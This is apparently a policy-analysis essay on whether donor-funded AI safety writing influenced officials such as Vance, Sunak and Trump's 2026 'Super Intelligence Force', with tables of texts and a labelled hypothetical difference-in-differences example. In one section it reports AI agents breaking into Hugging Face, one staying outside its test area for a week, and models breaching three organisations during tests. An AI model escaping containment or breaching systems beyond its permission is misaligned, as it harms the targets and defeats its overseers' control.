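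Vice President JD Vance, Douthat's next guest, told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (transcript of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat, 2025). Authors rarely get such direct evidence that someone so senior has read their work. Douthat had not asked whether Vance knew the scenario, so Vance had no obvious reason to claim he had read it.

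Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI. Kokotajlo's supporters could reasonably find this somewhat encouraging, since a politician who thought the danger was nonsense would have said no. But Vance's reason for doubt is also the standard argument against pausing. Because "AI 2027" describes a close race in which China steals American technology, a reader can finish it more worried about China than about AI.

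Most of what Vance said about AI in that interview did not resemble the scenario. He expected AI to affect jobs fairly gradually and compared it to the arrival of cash machines, which had not eliminated bank tellers. His main worry was that teenagers would prefer chatbots to each other. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* complained that he talked about productivity like a venture capitalist.

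The best-known statement of the administration's position came in February 2025, before "AI 2027" was published, when Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand wringing about safety" (Newcomer, *The Tech Quotes That Defined 2025*). The speech can therefore serve only as a baseline for his later remarks. His answer in Rome three months later was less dismissive, but the settings were very different. The Paris remark was part of a prepared speech about investment, while in Rome a sympathetic interviewer had just asked him about disaster.

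His government did not move towards Kokotajlo's position. Two weeks after the interview, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan did include research on how AI systems work and how to control them, but advisers could have taken that idea from many sources other than the scenario.

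Advocates still treat Vance's remark as a success. In August 2026, Rodriguez and Cox introduced Kokotajlo's sequel, "AI 2040: Plan A", by recalling that the first scenario had millions of readers, including the vice president. In the sequel, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, although the two governments had just agreed to a dialogue on the subject.

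Vance has also praised a text with no connection to AI safety donors. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical warning about unrestrained AI, and Vance said that what he had read of it sounded "very profound" (Political Wire, 2026). He was already receptive, having told Douthat a year earlier that he hoped the church would provide moral leadership on AI. According to The Dialog, he also said the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation and had the balance about right, so his praise did not mean he thought policy should change.

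### The Hugging Face attack and what followed

Officials paid more attention to the events of summer 2026 than to any publication. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that one had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. By then the FBI had a report of the incident. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control its speed.

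For some politicians, the attack confirmed a concern they already had. Baroness Berger had asked about superintelligence in the House of Lords months earlier. After the attack, she told Fortune that she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find news of it, and called for urgent action. Her complaint suggests that an event may not get much attention until somebody explains why it matters.

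The White House's response began on 29 September, when leading AI companies signed an accord. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary and as effectively letting the companies police themselves. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vance and the treasury secretary would also take part.

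The group must report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group's first tasks include a review of how agencies learn about AI-related hacks, breaches and system failures.

| Date | Speaker | Position on AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance, in Paris | Worrying about safety will not win the AI future |
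| May 2025 | Vance, to Douthat | Unsure whether America could pause, because China might not |
| May 2026 | Vance, on the encyclical | Balance safety against innovation and win the race |
| October 2026 | Clayton, on his new post | Falling behind increases the risks; being first helps to address them |

By October 2026 the administration was giving more attention to AI risk than it had in Paris, and it had assigned senior officials to study the subject. Some of the softer language came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain all of the change. The administration also still framed AI as a competition. Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high," which is close to what Kuiken had said about AGI 20 months earlier. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the administration still thought too much regulation could weaken the country against China.

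A count of the word "superintelligence" in federal documents would rise steeply after 29 September 2026, but the rise would be poor evidence that funding AI safety writing had influenced policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with a 2014 book about how superintelligence could go disastrously wrong. Companies later made it respectable, as when Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Trump used it as a more impressive name for AI in general, and it spread to every government agency without Bostrom's warning.

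The accord may owe more to Amodei's essay than to any donor-funded text. His first proposal was for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Seventeen days later, the accord provided for external auditors, according to the Associated Press. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, signed the accord, so it could have pressed for the idea directly. Many others had also proposed outside audits before him.

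### Whether publications supply words and events supply attention

These cases suggest the hypothesis that officials get their vocabulary from publications, and that events make them want to use it. This resembles Kingdon's policy windows, but concerns language more than proposals. Sunak's speech is the best support for it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI an urgent subject, and he described the worst danger by quoting an existing sentence. Berger also had her vocabulary before the attack. Senator Hawley's letter to OpenAI involved both an event and a publication, since the attack prompted him to write and he cited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

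The division is less clear in other cases. The extinction statement's famous signatories brought it worldwide attention without any accident. Events can also suggest remedies. OpenAI was slow to notice that its agent had escaped, which may explain why Clayton's group would review how the government learns of such failures. But incident reporting was not a new idea, since California had passed a law in 2025 requiring it from the largest AI developers.

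Officials can also describe what they see without borrowing words from a magazine. Anyone could have learned the phrase "going rogue" from films, and AI companies may have supplied wording when their chief executives met Sunak.

A fair test would use offices that had access to a publication before an event and similar offices that did not. The hypothesis predicts that the event will change the first group's language more. In a made-up example, the share of speeches on AI that use the loss-of-control frame might change as follows:

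| | Before the event | After the event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that received the publication | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Offices that did not | 8% | 13% | 5 points |

Assuming parallel trends, a difference-in-differences estimate would attribute 15 points of the first group's rise to the publication. If both groups rose by 20 points, the vocabulary came from the event or general news coverage, and the publication added nothing. If the first group's language had changed months before the event and then stayed level, the publication had its effect without the event. Either result would count against the hypothesis.

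Comparing American states would be an easier test. The 18 state committee reports on AI, most of which predate the attack, left out loss of control. If later reports describe that danger in states where nobody consulted the nonprofits or read their work, events alone are enough to change how policymakers frame AI safety. If it appears mainly in reports that cite the nonprofits' publications, the case that publications influence framing is stronger. A researcher should choose which distinctive phrases to look for before reading the reports.

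### How many of the texts had a patron

| Text | Who paid | Best evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on a pause | Donors to the Future of Life Institute | Little; no government ordered a pause |
| Extinction statement | Donors to the Center for AI Safety | Sunak quoted it |
| Hogarth's essay | The Financial Times, a commercial newspaper | The government appointed its author |
| Report on the taskforce | Donors to and clients of the Tony Blair Institute | The chair reported to the prime minister |
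| "Situational Awareness" | No known patron | A commission made a similar proposal |
| "AI 2027" | Donors to Kokotajlo's nonprofit | Vance said he had read it |
| Papal encyclical | The Catholic Church | Vance praised it |
| METR and Redwood investigation | Donors to the two nonprofits | Hawley cited it |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | None; the author runs Anthropic | The accord included outside auditors |

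Donor-funded organisations produced five of the nine publications. AI safety donors mattered to four of these. The fifth came from the Tony Blair Institute. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing power for AI. The extinction statement was only one sentence, and the open letter was hardly a publication in the usual sense. If we count just magazines, newsletters, funded news posts and report series, only the Blair Institute's report and the investigation of OpenAI could qualify. None of the nine appeared in a subsidised magazine, and no reporter on a fellowship wrote any of them.

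This list can't provide a success rate, because it includes only texts that officials noticed. It also leaves out work that influenced aides without a public trace, which is where a small newsletter might do best. Still, there is little sign in it that spending more produced more influence. Sunak, for example, quoted a sentence that must have cost almost nothing to write and that drew its authority from the people who signed it.

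The donors may have mattered earlier, when the writers were learning the subject. Aschenbrenner worked at the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, before he joined OpenAI. The statement's organisers could attract prominent signatories partly because donors had spent years funding research on extinction risk. If that spending helped to create the ideas, looking only at who paid for the final text will underestimate its influence. But Aschenbrenner's career should also caution those donors. A community worried about losing control of AI helped to train him, yet the part of his argument closest to a government commission's recommendations was the race with China.
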